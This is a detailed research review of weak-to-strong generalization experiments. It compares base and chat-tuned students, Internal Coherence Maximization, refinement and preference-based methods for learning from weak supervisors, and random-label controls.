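| Student with correct labels | Same student with weak labels | What the supervisor's errors cost |

The last three differences are 18, 8 and 12 points for the invented base student, and 0, −2 and 12 points for the chat-tuned student. If the two are versions of the same model, chat training added 28 points before either was trained on weak labels.

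Random labels are an imperfect control. On the blog-post dataset they pushed accuracy below the zero-shot score, which is the fairer floor in such cases. Hase and colleagues tried to isolate the format another way, using trivially simple questions with correct answers, laid out like the real test. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, even though the format stayed the same, so they concluded that the examples did more than teach the format. Their control replaces the real questions, which random labels keep, so running both would show whether the student needed to see only the format or the actual questions too.

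## How much of prompting's strength comes from chat training?

A student may do well when prompted because of its chat training, its size, or similar material in its pretraining data. Prompting base models helps separate these causes. On one test of moral judgement, chat training raised zero-shot accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while moving from a small base model to a large one raised it by roughly 20. Prompted chat models can also perform well below base models that have been trained further, so chat training does not necessarily bring out all of a student's knowledge.

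### Strong prompting without chat training

Burns and colleagues considered whether their PGRs were high simply because it may be easy to get a strong model to show what it knows. On seven representative language tasks, they compared three methods across base models of many sizes: a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on correct labels. Both kinds of prompt gave poor results at most sizes, but accuracy improved drastically among the largest models, where the five-example prompt was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. None of these models had chat training, so a student can do well with a prompt even if it hasn't been trained for chat.

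Five correct labels are still supervision, so the researchers repeated the test with weak labels in the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with the quality of the supervisor. Small students did worse when prompted with weak labels than after ordinary fine-tuning on them, but the largest did as well or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

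Prompting the largest base students with five weak labels could therefore help them about as much as training them on a whole set of weak labels. This may be partly because prompting doesn't change the student's weights, so the student has less opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Prompts with random labels can help to show whether the five labels need to be informative at all.

### The leakage conjecture

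Burns and colleagues doubted that prompting would work as well on superhuman models. They conjectured that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt should work especially well when it resembles the model's pretraining data. A superhuman model may have abilities that no human wrote down, perhaps because it acquired them through reinforcement learning, and prompting might not elicit those as easily.

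If leakage has inflated a student's prompted score, the improvement over that score after training on weak labels may understate how much such labels could help a future model whose abilities are harder to elicit by prompting.

Two other results in the same paper fit the conjecture. In chess, which the models already knew from pretraining, a prompt sometimes beat training on very weak labels. In the second result, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. Nobody could prompt those models to name what was in a picture, yet after training on AlexNet's labels they did much better than AlexNet. Chess and image recognition differ in many ways besides leakage, so the contrast is only suggestive. A proper test would compare prompting with fine-tuning on tasks of similar difficulty, some common in the pretraining text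 and some absent from it. Burns and colleagues list a test of the conjecture as future work.

### How a base model can label its own data

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat models more directly. The goal was to train a base model for a task without external labels. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. If a model has a concept of a correct solution, it should be able to predict any label from the others when they all follow that concept. Labels that follow no single concept should be harder to predict.

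ICM gives each set of labels a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

D is the set of labelled examples, x is a question, y is its label, and P is the probability the base model gives y when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. The sum measures what the researchers call mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled "true". The weight α started at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. They penalised contradictions because a model could otherwise make every label easy to predict by labelling everything "true".

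No computer could try every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and removes any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones have a much higher chance of selection.
3. The base model reads the labelled examples and chooses the more probable label for the new one.
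4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries each consistent pair of labels and takes the pair with the higher score.
5. If the total score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by an amount d, the change stays with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck early. For example, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% at a temperature of 1. On average, ICM needed between two and four steps per example. Wen and colleagues then put the finished labels in a long prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them.

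Without the random labels at the start, the model performed close to chance, which the researchers attribute to a lack of context about the task. But the labels did not have to be correct. When every starting label was wrong, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell only moderately. The base model evidently already contained much of the relevant knowledge but could not use it without a few examples of the task.

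Researchers disagree about which part of ICM contributes most to its accuracy. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability. In an online discussion of their paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who was mentoring follow-up research had become more sceptical of this. Another, who had been replicating the method, thought that logical consistency contributed much more, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that indicate what the model should look for. The dispute matters less for a comparison with chat models, because ICM uses a short task description and some logical rules but no correct labels. Its accuracy therefore still shows how much a base model can do without correct labels.

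### Base models before and after training

Wen and colleagues used four yes-or-no tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model judges whether an answer to a question is correct. On GSM8K-verification, it judges whether a worked solution to a maths problem is right, and on Alpaca, which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it decides which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test.

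The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns show results after the researchers fine-tuned Llama base models on different sets of labels. The dataset labels are the correct answers for every task except Alpaca, where each label is one person's judgement. The zero-shot figure for author gender is the one Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to this team.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Dataset labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
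|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K-verification | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author gender | about 65 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The zero-shot scores for GSM8K-verification and Alpaca were no better than guessing, even though the researchers used a highly optimised prompt that makes a base model behave like a general assistant. The base model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca had 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not make prompting work. After training on labels from ICM, the same models came within about a point of those trained on correct labels. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and reran the method. One of them also reproduced the findings on a different base model with separate code.

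Wen and colleagues also prompted commercial chat models, which had already had extensive training on human demonstrations and preferences. ICM did better than these models on author gender and on the three benchmarks, where they describe the margin as large. A chat-tuned student can thus enter a weak-to-strong experiment with a good deal of ability that a plain request does not bring out but weak labels may.

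Human labels had mixed success. On Alpaca, models did better with ICM labels than with single human judgements. For author gender, five people recruited online got only 60% of the test questions right, and their labels for the 48 training examples were 53.8% correct. Prompting the model with those labels also failed to bring out what it could do. This is a rare case in which the weak supervisors were real people and the model was better than them at the task.

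Better human labels are harder to beat. The team trained two reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model on 5,000 comparisons, one with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products and the other with labels from a version of ICM for large datasets. The human-labelled reward model was more accurate on average, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66% while most of the other reward models were near chance. The team then trained an assistant with each reward model. The assistants did equally well overall, but the one trained with human labels was better at maths and code, while the other scored higher on chat and safety. Good chat training may therefore improve a prompted model's maths and code in ways that the base model's own judgement cannot, at least with this method.

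### Was the comparison fair to the chat models?

The chat models got a prompt with no examples, whereas the models with ICM labels either got examples in the prompt, up to 160 for Alpaca, or were fine-tuned for three passes on two thousand or more. Some of the margin must come from these examples. A fairer comparison would give the chat model the same examples or fine-tuning as the base model.

Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a commercial chat model, to judge each training example ten times and took the majority answer as the label. They then fine-tuned Llama base models on these labels in the same way as on the others. The resulting models were 9 points less accurate than those trained with ICM on TruthfulQA, but the difference was under 3 points on each of the other tasks. These results make it plausible that much of ICM's large margin came from task-specific training rather than from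 a lack of ability in chat models. They don't show how accurate any prompted chat model was, because GPT-4o is a different model from Llama's chat versions and a student can outperform its supervisor.

On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as human labels. The researchers suspect that the human data in GPT-4o's post-training limits how well it can judge helpfulness. If so, preference training can limit a prompted score as well as raise it.

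Prompt format can also distort a comparison. In a personal project, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a base model got about 65% on part of TruthfulQA with a zero-shot prompt. The chat version of Llama 3.1 405B at first got 50%, because 25–30% of its replies were empty. If the script counted empty replies as wrong, the chat model was right on 67–71% of the questions it did answer, slightly more than the base model. One small, informal project is weak evidence about the models, but it shows how easily an output problem can look like a lack of knowledge. Base model scores are no more reliable, as shown by the higher zero-shot score that Shrivastava and colleagues measured on the author-gender task.

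It is also unclear how familiar the chat models were with the tasks. In the paper, the researchers suggest that commercial chat models are already heavily optimised for popular benchmarks like these. But in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that to their knowledge Llama's chat model had no direct training on the tasks they tested. Both can be true, since a developer can optimise a model for mathematics without training it to mark someone else's solution. But they support different readings of the results. Poor results after direct practice would suggest that chat training is surprisingly bad at drawing out knowledge, whereas poor results from a model that had never practised judging claims as true or false would have more to do with the task being unfamiliar.

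*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) avoids the mismatch by using the same chat model in every condition. The model predicts how a described persona would answer a question, given no examples, examples with ICM labels, examples with correct labels, or examples whose labels are as accurate as ICM's but less coherent with one another. Differences between conditions must therefore come from the examples. Running the same prompts on the model's base version would also show how much chat training adds with and without examples.

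### Moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei came closer to a matched comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). They tested base and chat versions of four open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. They tested the chat versions with a zero-shot prompt, a long prompt containing human-labelled examples, or fine-tuning on human labels. For the base versions, they used a zero-shot prompt, ICM, or fine-tuning on ICM's labels.

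Their first dataset was 2,024 items sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". With a zero-shot prompt, the smaller Llama base model barely beat chance and the larger one scored about 75%. The chat versions of both scored about 8 points higher. Adding examples to the prompt helped the chat models very little. ICM reached at least 81% with every model, beat all the prompted chat models, and matched or exceeded the chat models trained on human labels.

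This partly answers the objection that Wen and colleagues only prompted their chat models, because the chat models here did get examples and hardly improved. Base models usually benefit much more from examples, as Llama-2-70b did on maths problems in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. A likely reason is that chat training has already taught the model most of what the examples would show about how to answer. If so, chat training and a few good examples would produce much the same improvement. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test this by giving the base models human-labelled examples.

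ICM labels many items together and can use one to settle another, while a model with a zero-shot prompt judges each item alone. Norm Bank also includes logically paired statements, which ICM's rule against contradictions could exploit. ICM's lead over the chat models may therefore come partly from this extra information, as well as from knowledge hidden in the base model.

The second dataset was ETHICS, which Burns and colleagues also used. The chat models again did substantially better than the base models with a zero-shot prompt. In a repeat of the 2023 experiments, a chat-tuned student should therefore start well ahead of a base model on these tasks. ICM outperformed all the prompted models, but chat models fine-tuned on human labels did better still. Fine-tuning base models on ICM's labels closed that gap on most parts of the dataset.

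The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the models fine-tuned on human labels started from chat versions, while those fine-tuned on ICM labels started from base versions. Either the starting model or the labels could explain the difference. Fine-tuning a base model on the human labels would have separated the two effects.

Alizadeh and colleagues also measured how often models failed to affirm basic rights for people of 213 different identities. The base models failed in 12% of cases, the chat models in 10% and ICM in 4%. ICM's low rate is poor evidence of hidden moral knowledge, because if the right response to every statement is to affirm it, a method that gives all the statements the same positive label gets a perfect score. ICM favours labels that are easy to predict from one another, and these statements often differ only in the group they mention. Chat training removed only about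 a sixth of the base models' errors, and this comparison is more informative because neither the base nor the chat models had ICM's advantage.

### Chat training, scale and leakage

The moral-judgement results allow a rough comparison between chat training and scale. On Norm Bank, the small Llama base model scored a little over 50% and the large one about 75%. Adding 8 points for chat training puts the small chat model at around 60%, well below the large base model. On the utilitarian part of ETHICS, zero-shot accuracy rose from 52% for the small base model to 76% for the large one. The prompted scores of Burns and colleagues' base students also improved sharply with size.

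These figures come from one family of models and a few moral tests, so the ratio is not a general rule. OLMo2, with only 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest Llama model on ETHICS, and its pretraining data may be part of the reason. The 70-billion-parameter base model in Wen and colleagues' experiments also scored at chance on Alpaca, the closest of the four tasks to reward modelling. Alpaca involves comparing two assistant replies, which is probably rare in ordinary text but very common in preference training, so chat training may well contribute more than scale on a task like this.

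These studies don't show how much leakage contributed. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they give several reasons not to worry much about contamination. The base models did poorly with a zero-shot prompt, and the researchers had changed the format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The format change weakens the evidence from the poor scores, because a model may have read the original questions and answers and still do badly when they are reformatted. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that the knowledge came from elsewhere. Their other evidence is somewhat stronger. Earlier research had found that even random rewards improved the benchmark scores of Qwen models, a sign of leakage, but not those of Llama models. The comparisons used for the Claude assistant were also absent from Claude's pretraining data.

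ETHICS shows why leakage is difficult to separate from ability. Some of its commonsense cases come from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly and others give a verdict. A model pretrained on those discussions would have been exposed to human judgements of situations in the test. Of the parts of ETHICS that Alizadeh and colleagues report, the small Llama model had its best zero-shot score on commonsense cases, at 65%. ICM raised that score to 86%, and raised Mistral's from 67% to 96%. If leakage was responsible, it seems to have helped at least as much after ICM as with a plain prompt, contrary to what one would expect from the conjecture of Burns and colleagues. But this evidence is only suggestive without a measure of how much of the forum was in each model's pretraining data.

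In a weak-to-strong experiment, a chat-tuned student's prompted score is therefore a poor estimate of what chat training contributed. If a 70-billion-parameter student scores 83% on Norm Bank, about 8 of those points would come from chat training, since its base version already got 75%. The rest would come from scale, leakage and whatever else the model picked up in pretraining. Even on a task where the base version is at chance, chat training may not account for all of the prompted accuracy above 50%, since a few examples could have produced much of it in the base model too.

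## What happens when chat-tuned models are trained on weak labels?

Chat-tuned students often become less accurate when they learn to copy a weak supervisor's answers. Several teams have found this with different models and tasks. The loss can shrink, or even become a gain, if the student first rewrites the weak answers or learns from comparisons between answers. Base students can also lose accuracy from copying, but they seem to gain more often, probably because they start with lower accuracy.

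### Learning to talk like a pirate

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) used two of OpenAI's chat models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, as students. In one task, the student had to learn to talk like a pirate. The researchers told small models such as Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 general questions in pirate style, then fine-tuned the students on the answers. The small models usually got the style right but often got the facts wrong. For example, Falcon opened with a pirate greeting but said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

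The task is informative because the pirate style came from the weak labels, while the student presumably knew most of the facts already. GPT-4o gave the student's answers separate scores out of ten for content and style, on 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and 100 from TruthfulQA. The style score shows what the student learned from its supervisor, and any fall in the content score shows how much the training worsened the content, two effects that an ordinary accuracy test would mix.

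The students learned the style, but their content scores were substantially lower than before training, and the drop was larger with worse supervisors. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo could list words that rhyme with "instruct" before training. Afterwards, it greeted the user like a pirate and said it would give some rhymes, but didn't list any.

That last example also shows that a lower content score doesn't always mean more factual errors. The judge's instructions included helpfulness, depth and detail under content, so a student that copied a small model's sparse answers would lose points without learning anything false. The supervisors' answers may have been less detailed than usual because their instructions required a pirate-style reply even when the model did not know the answer.

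### False biographies

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives exact scores before and after training. Its aim was to teach the students to write about women more often. The researchers had a language model write short biographies of notable women in 52 male-dominated occupations and then insert factual errors to imitate those of a weak supervisor. One biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. The students learned to give these biographies when asked for a famous person in each occupation.

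| Student | Training data | Accuracy of biographies (out of 10) | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | False biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Biographies the student had improved | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | False biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Biographies the student had improved | 8.77 | 98% |

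GPT-4o-mini already wrote 92% of its stories about women, so training on the false biographies could raise that share by at most 8 percentage points, less than was possible for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The training also lowered its accuracy by almost 2 points, a larger drop than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

The accuracy test covered the same 52 women as the training data, so the students were probably repeating some of the false facts they had learned. This is good evidence that students copy errors, but it doesn't show whether the training also makes their answers worse on other subjects. The pirate task is more informative about that, because its test questions came from different datasets than its training questions.

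### Why copying costs accuracy

Somerstep and colleagues explain the loss by saying that the student learns to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. They support this with a simplified mathematical model in which the strong model can behave in several ways, such as answering like an ordinary assistant or like a pirate. The supervisor demonstrates the right behaviour but makes errors. Training pulls the student towards the weak labels, while a second force of strength η holds it near its original behaviour. The student's expected error then satisfies

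$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{student}}^2$$

where the two ε² terms are the squared errors of the supervisor and of the untrained student. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) With η at zero, the student takes on all of the supervisor's error. With a very large η, it keeps all of its own, which in the pirate task means that it still talks like an ordinary assistant. Values in between leave it with some of each. The model is a linear regression, so it can only illustrate what happens in a language model.

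One experiment fits this prediction well. The researchers could not use Burns and colleagues' confidence loss because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its GPT models' weights. Instead, they trained GPT-4o-mini on two answers to every question, one from the supervisor and one of its own. The model kept most of its accuracy but learned much less of the pirate style.

### Rewriting the weak answers

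If the student already has the knowledge and lacks only the style, it can write better training answers than its supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues call this refinement, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers put a few weakly labelled examples in a prompt: five for the pirate task, three for GSM8K and two for MATH, a set of harder mathematical problems.
2. They add another training question, and the student answers it with the examples in view.
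3. They repeat this for the remaining training questions.
4. They fine-tune the student on its own new answers.

On the Billy the Kid question, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate greeting but named Paul Newman. The table below compares refinement with two other methods for GPT-4o-mini, using published scores averaged over four supervisors. In the two-stage method, GPT-3.5-Turbo copies the weak answers and GPT-4o-mini then copies GPT-3.5-Turbo.

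| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Two-stage copying | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers plus the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

On TruthfulQA, refinement and two-stage copying gave the same average style score, but refinement gave almost twice the content score. The student therefore didn't have to give up accuracy to learn the style. On AlpacaEval, refinement taught less of the style than copying did.

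The researchers also derive an upper bound on the error after refinement:

$$\text{error} \ \lesssim\ \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n_{\text{re}}} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-\rho\, n_{\text{ICL}}}$$

The first term falls as the number of rewritten answers, n_re, increases. In that term, d is the number of input variables and σ² is the noise in the answers. The second term is the risk that the student picks up the wrong behaviour from the examples. It shrinks exponentially with the number of weak examples in the prompt, n_ICL, but more slowly if the supervisor is poor, because ρ is then smaller. The weight α_k is how strongly the student favours behaviour k before it sees any examples, and k* is the behaviour the researchers want.

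Chat training would affect this formula through the weights. Fewer weak examples are needed if chat training makes the desired behaviour more likely from the start, and more are needed if it makes the student keep responding in its usual assistant style. The formula also assumes that the student is already capable of the desired behaviour, which is a safe assumption for GPT-3.5-Turbo and pirate talk.

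After refinement, the facts in the training data come from the student, and the weak answers contribute only what the student infers from them. In another version of the method, the student reads the weak answers, describes their style in one sentence, and follows that sentence as an instruction when it writes new answers, which improved the style scores. A chat model could presumably have followed such an instruction from the start, but the researchers left the instruction out of training and testing so that any change in style had to come from the labels.

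### Mathematics, where style is not the point

For mathematics, the supervisors were small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models trained on correct solutions before they wrote the weak ones. GPT-4o counted a student's answer as correct only if both the reasoning and the final result matched the answer key. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo to copy the weak solutions never improved its accuracy on GSM8K or MATH with any of the three supervisors, and often lowered it substantially. Refinement raised its accuracy above the starting level on both datasets.

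For GPT-4o-mini, refinement again worked better than copying, but the gains over the untrained model were limited. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that such a student may need more sophisticated methods. GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may instead have already brought out most of what it could do on these well-known problems. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Somerstep and colleagues argue in their discussion that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats a version of itself that had no weak supervision. This test is stricter than requiring the student to beat its supervisor, and students trained by direct copying failed it throughout the GPT-3.5-Turbo maths experiments.

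Both students in these experiments are chat models, and neither was tested in its base version. (The paper uses "base model" to mean the chat model before the new fine-tuning.) The mathematical theory, by contrast, describes an unaligned strong model that still needs to learn how to behave. The results therefore don't show whether chat training makes a student more likely to copy errors, less likely, or neither.

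They also allow a second explanation, that fine-tuning on a hundred narrow answers damages the student's earlier chat training no matter who wrote them. The losses are larger with worse supervisors, which favours error copying, because general damage should depend less on who wrote the answers. A better check is to train a chat model on its own answers, which contain none of a supervisor's errors.

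### Copying an answer or learning a direction

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on its own answers. Its average score on eight standard tests fell 1.2 points, from 63.9 to 62.7. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the same model on answers from weaker models lowered its average by 7.8 points, to 56.1. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning alone does some damage and that the quality of the answers accounts for most of the larger loss.

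The same weak answers improved the student when they were used as preference pairs. Geng and colleagues paired better and worse answers from weak models and trained the student on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The student therefore learns from the difference between the two. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.5, even though the preferred answers came from models weaker than itself.

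A toy experiment shows why fine-tuning on example answers and preference training have such different effects. A small Llama chat model put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings moved the average towards the examples, to 4.4. Training the model to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, far beyond the preferred answers. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Preference training moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, so it improves a model only if that direction is a good one.

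*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a student and scored it on two tests that measure how often a model's answers beat reference answers. Before training, the student averaged 35.2. After training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter chat model that averaged 22.8, it fell to 23.4. When the small model had extra preference training before it wrote the answers, the student averaged 35.9, close to its starting score. But ordinary DPO had raised the small model's average to 37.8, so a supervisor with that training was no longer weaker than the student on these tests.

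In both cases, the Qwen student finished close to its supervisor's level. The Llama student did even worse, falling from 26.5 to 14.1 after training on labels from a supervisor that scored 21.8. Adding the confidence loss recovered only about 2 points for each student, leaving both about 10 points below where they started. Burns and colleagues got their best results with this loss, but they used base students and yes-or-no questions.

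The paper's own method uses the difference between a weak model after preference training and the same model before it:

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

π is the probability of answer y to question x, so Δ is positive for answers that the training made more likely. The weak model favours words with a high Δ when it writes the training answers. The student then learns from these answers, first by copying and then by DPO. This raised the Qwen student's average to 52.7. Its scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point, whereas copying ordinary weak answers had lowered all seven. The better method apparently improved how the student writes but left its knowledge about the same.

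*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same difference to reasoning. The student, R1-Distill-7B, had already been trained in long step-by-step reasoning and scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The supervisor, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 51.3%. When the student learned to match the supervisor's word probabilities, its score fell to roughly 50%. When it learned only from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the supervisor, its score rose to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which started further ahead of the supervisor, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

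The small supervisor had improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so correct answers contributed indirectly to these gains. The experiment shows that a strong student can benefit from a weak model's training, but not that the student could have improved if nobody had known the correct answers.

### Base students can lose accuracy too

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* trained base students on long written solutions from smaller reasoning models. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2% of MATH problems before training. Its accuracy rose to 71.2% after it trained on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 59.0%, but fell to 52.0% after it trained on solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solved 32.2%. The paper's version of PGR uses the same student after reinforcement learning as its ceiling. By this measure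 the second result scores 41%, even though training lowered the student's accuracy by 8 points.

Error copying is therefore not limited to chat-tuned students. The student's score rose to 69.2% when it was trained only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the correct final answer. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports a similar pattern on MATH. In one comparison, training on 6,000 weak solutions gave 10.0%, while training on a "gold" set of only 644, presumably those with correct answers, gave 15.6%. Choosing the correct solutions requires an answer key, so this is no longer purely weak supervision, but the results suggest that the wrong solutions were lowering the scores.

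Base students can gain from copying a better supervisor even when they are already slightly ahead of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor was a little less accurate than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it had learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, and the student had not. Qwen2.5-14B, another base student, improved on all four maths tests after copying the same supervisor. R1-Distill-7B could already reason at length, so it had less to learn from a small model and was more likely to be harmed by copying its mistakes. This probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of the base students, though the training methods and tests also differed.

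Reinforcement learning can also use weak answers without copying their wording. *SwS* (2025) took a Qwen2.5-7B-Base student that had already been through an initial round of reinforcement learning, and used a generally weaker maths model to supply reference answers to new problems. It removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed and kept those where the supervisor seemed reliable but the student struggled. The student improved further. It had no chat training, but because of the initial round it was no longer an ordinary base model.

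*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used much older models, GPT-2 small as the supervisor and GPT-2 medium as the student. On a task of recognising unsafe requests, the supervisor scored 72.5% and the student scored 75.0% after training on its labels, against a ceiling of 86.3%. GPT-2 had no chat training, so chat training cannot explain the gain. But the results omit the student's score before training, so they show only that the student beat its supervisor.

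Their result for toxic text has the same gap and also a calculation error. The average toxicity score, where lower is better, was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The formula gives a PGR of 0.63, but the published figure is 0.373, which is the share of the difference between the weak model and the ceiling that the student did not recover.

### Student types and baselines

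The table gives one or two examples from each study. Scores are percentages or averages on different tests, except in the first row, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Student | Training before the experiment | Score before weak training | After copying weak answers | After another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Instruction and preference training | 8.8 out of 10 | 6.8 | 8.8 with improved answers |
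| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction and preference training | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 with preference pairs |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction and preference training | 35.2 | 23.4 | 52.7 with contrastive answers |
| Feng and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B | Training for reasoning | 56.7 | About 50 | 63.1 with the supervisor's change |
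| *SwS* | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning | Reported | Not tested | Higher, with filtered answers |
| *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None (base model) | 60.2 | 52.0 or 71.2, depending on the supervisor | 69.2 or 79.0 with correct solutions only |
| *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | Qwen2.5-14B | None (base model) | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 with correct solutions only |
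| Ye and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | None (base model) | Not reported | 75.0 | Not applicable |

Copying the weak answers lowered the score of every student in the table that had instruction, preference or reasoning training. Among the base students with a known starting score, it helped in two cases and hurt in one. The other methods helped or did no harm, but some used information beyond the weak answers, such as an answer key. The table covers only a few studies, with different supervisors and tasks, so the pattern may not hold generally.

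Some researchers now routinely check the student's starting score. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports zero-shot and few-shot scores for its students, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, to confirm that these models outperform their supervisors before any training.

None of the studies in the table trains the base and chat versions of one model on the same weak labels. Geng and colleagues come fairly close, with two students built on Llama 3 base models. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had only instruction tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had preference training. Both lost accuracy when trained to copy weak answers and gained accuracy when trained to prefer a weak answer over a weaker one. The two students did not get the same weak answers, but the result suggests that instruction tuning alone is enough for copying to lower accuracy.

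Two papers may also provide an accidental comparison between a base student and a chat student. Somerstep and colleagues took their weak maths solutions from another team, apparently the one behind *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, whose student was the base model Llama-2-70b. If so, both students learned from the same weak solutions. Llama-2-70b did poorly on maths problems with a zero-shot prompt, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The chat student, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was already much better at such problems, and its accuracy often fell after training. The two models also differ in developer and pretraining, so chat training is only one possible reason for the different results.

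In a matched experiment, if the base and chat versions of a model finished at about the same accuracy, the difference in their gains would come entirely from their starting scores. If the chat version finished higher, its chat tuning would have protected some of its knowledge or given it skills it could not learn from the weak labels.

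## Do weak labels add information, or only name the task?

On familiar tasks, a few examples with random labels can improve a base model more than half as much as correctly labeled ones would. Part of what a student seems to learn from a weak supervisor may therefore come from seeing the questions and the answer format. But the content of the labels still matters, because students of better supervisors end up more accurate, and for some tasks the questions alone don't reveal what the researchers want.

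### What a random label can show

Weak labels might carry information about which answers are right, or they might only show the student what kind of question it faces and how to respond, after which it relies on what it already knows. The random-label control tests this by training the student on labels assigned by coin flip. If the student improves as much as it does with weak labels, it did not need their content to improve.

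In a balanced yes-or-no task, a label that is right with probability q carries

$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information about the correct answer, provided that the errors don't depend on the question. A correct label carries 1 bit, a random label none, and a label from a supervisor with 65% accuracy about 0.07. That is very little help on any single question. But picking one task out of a thousand candidates takes only about 10 bits, so in principle some 150 such labels would be enough.

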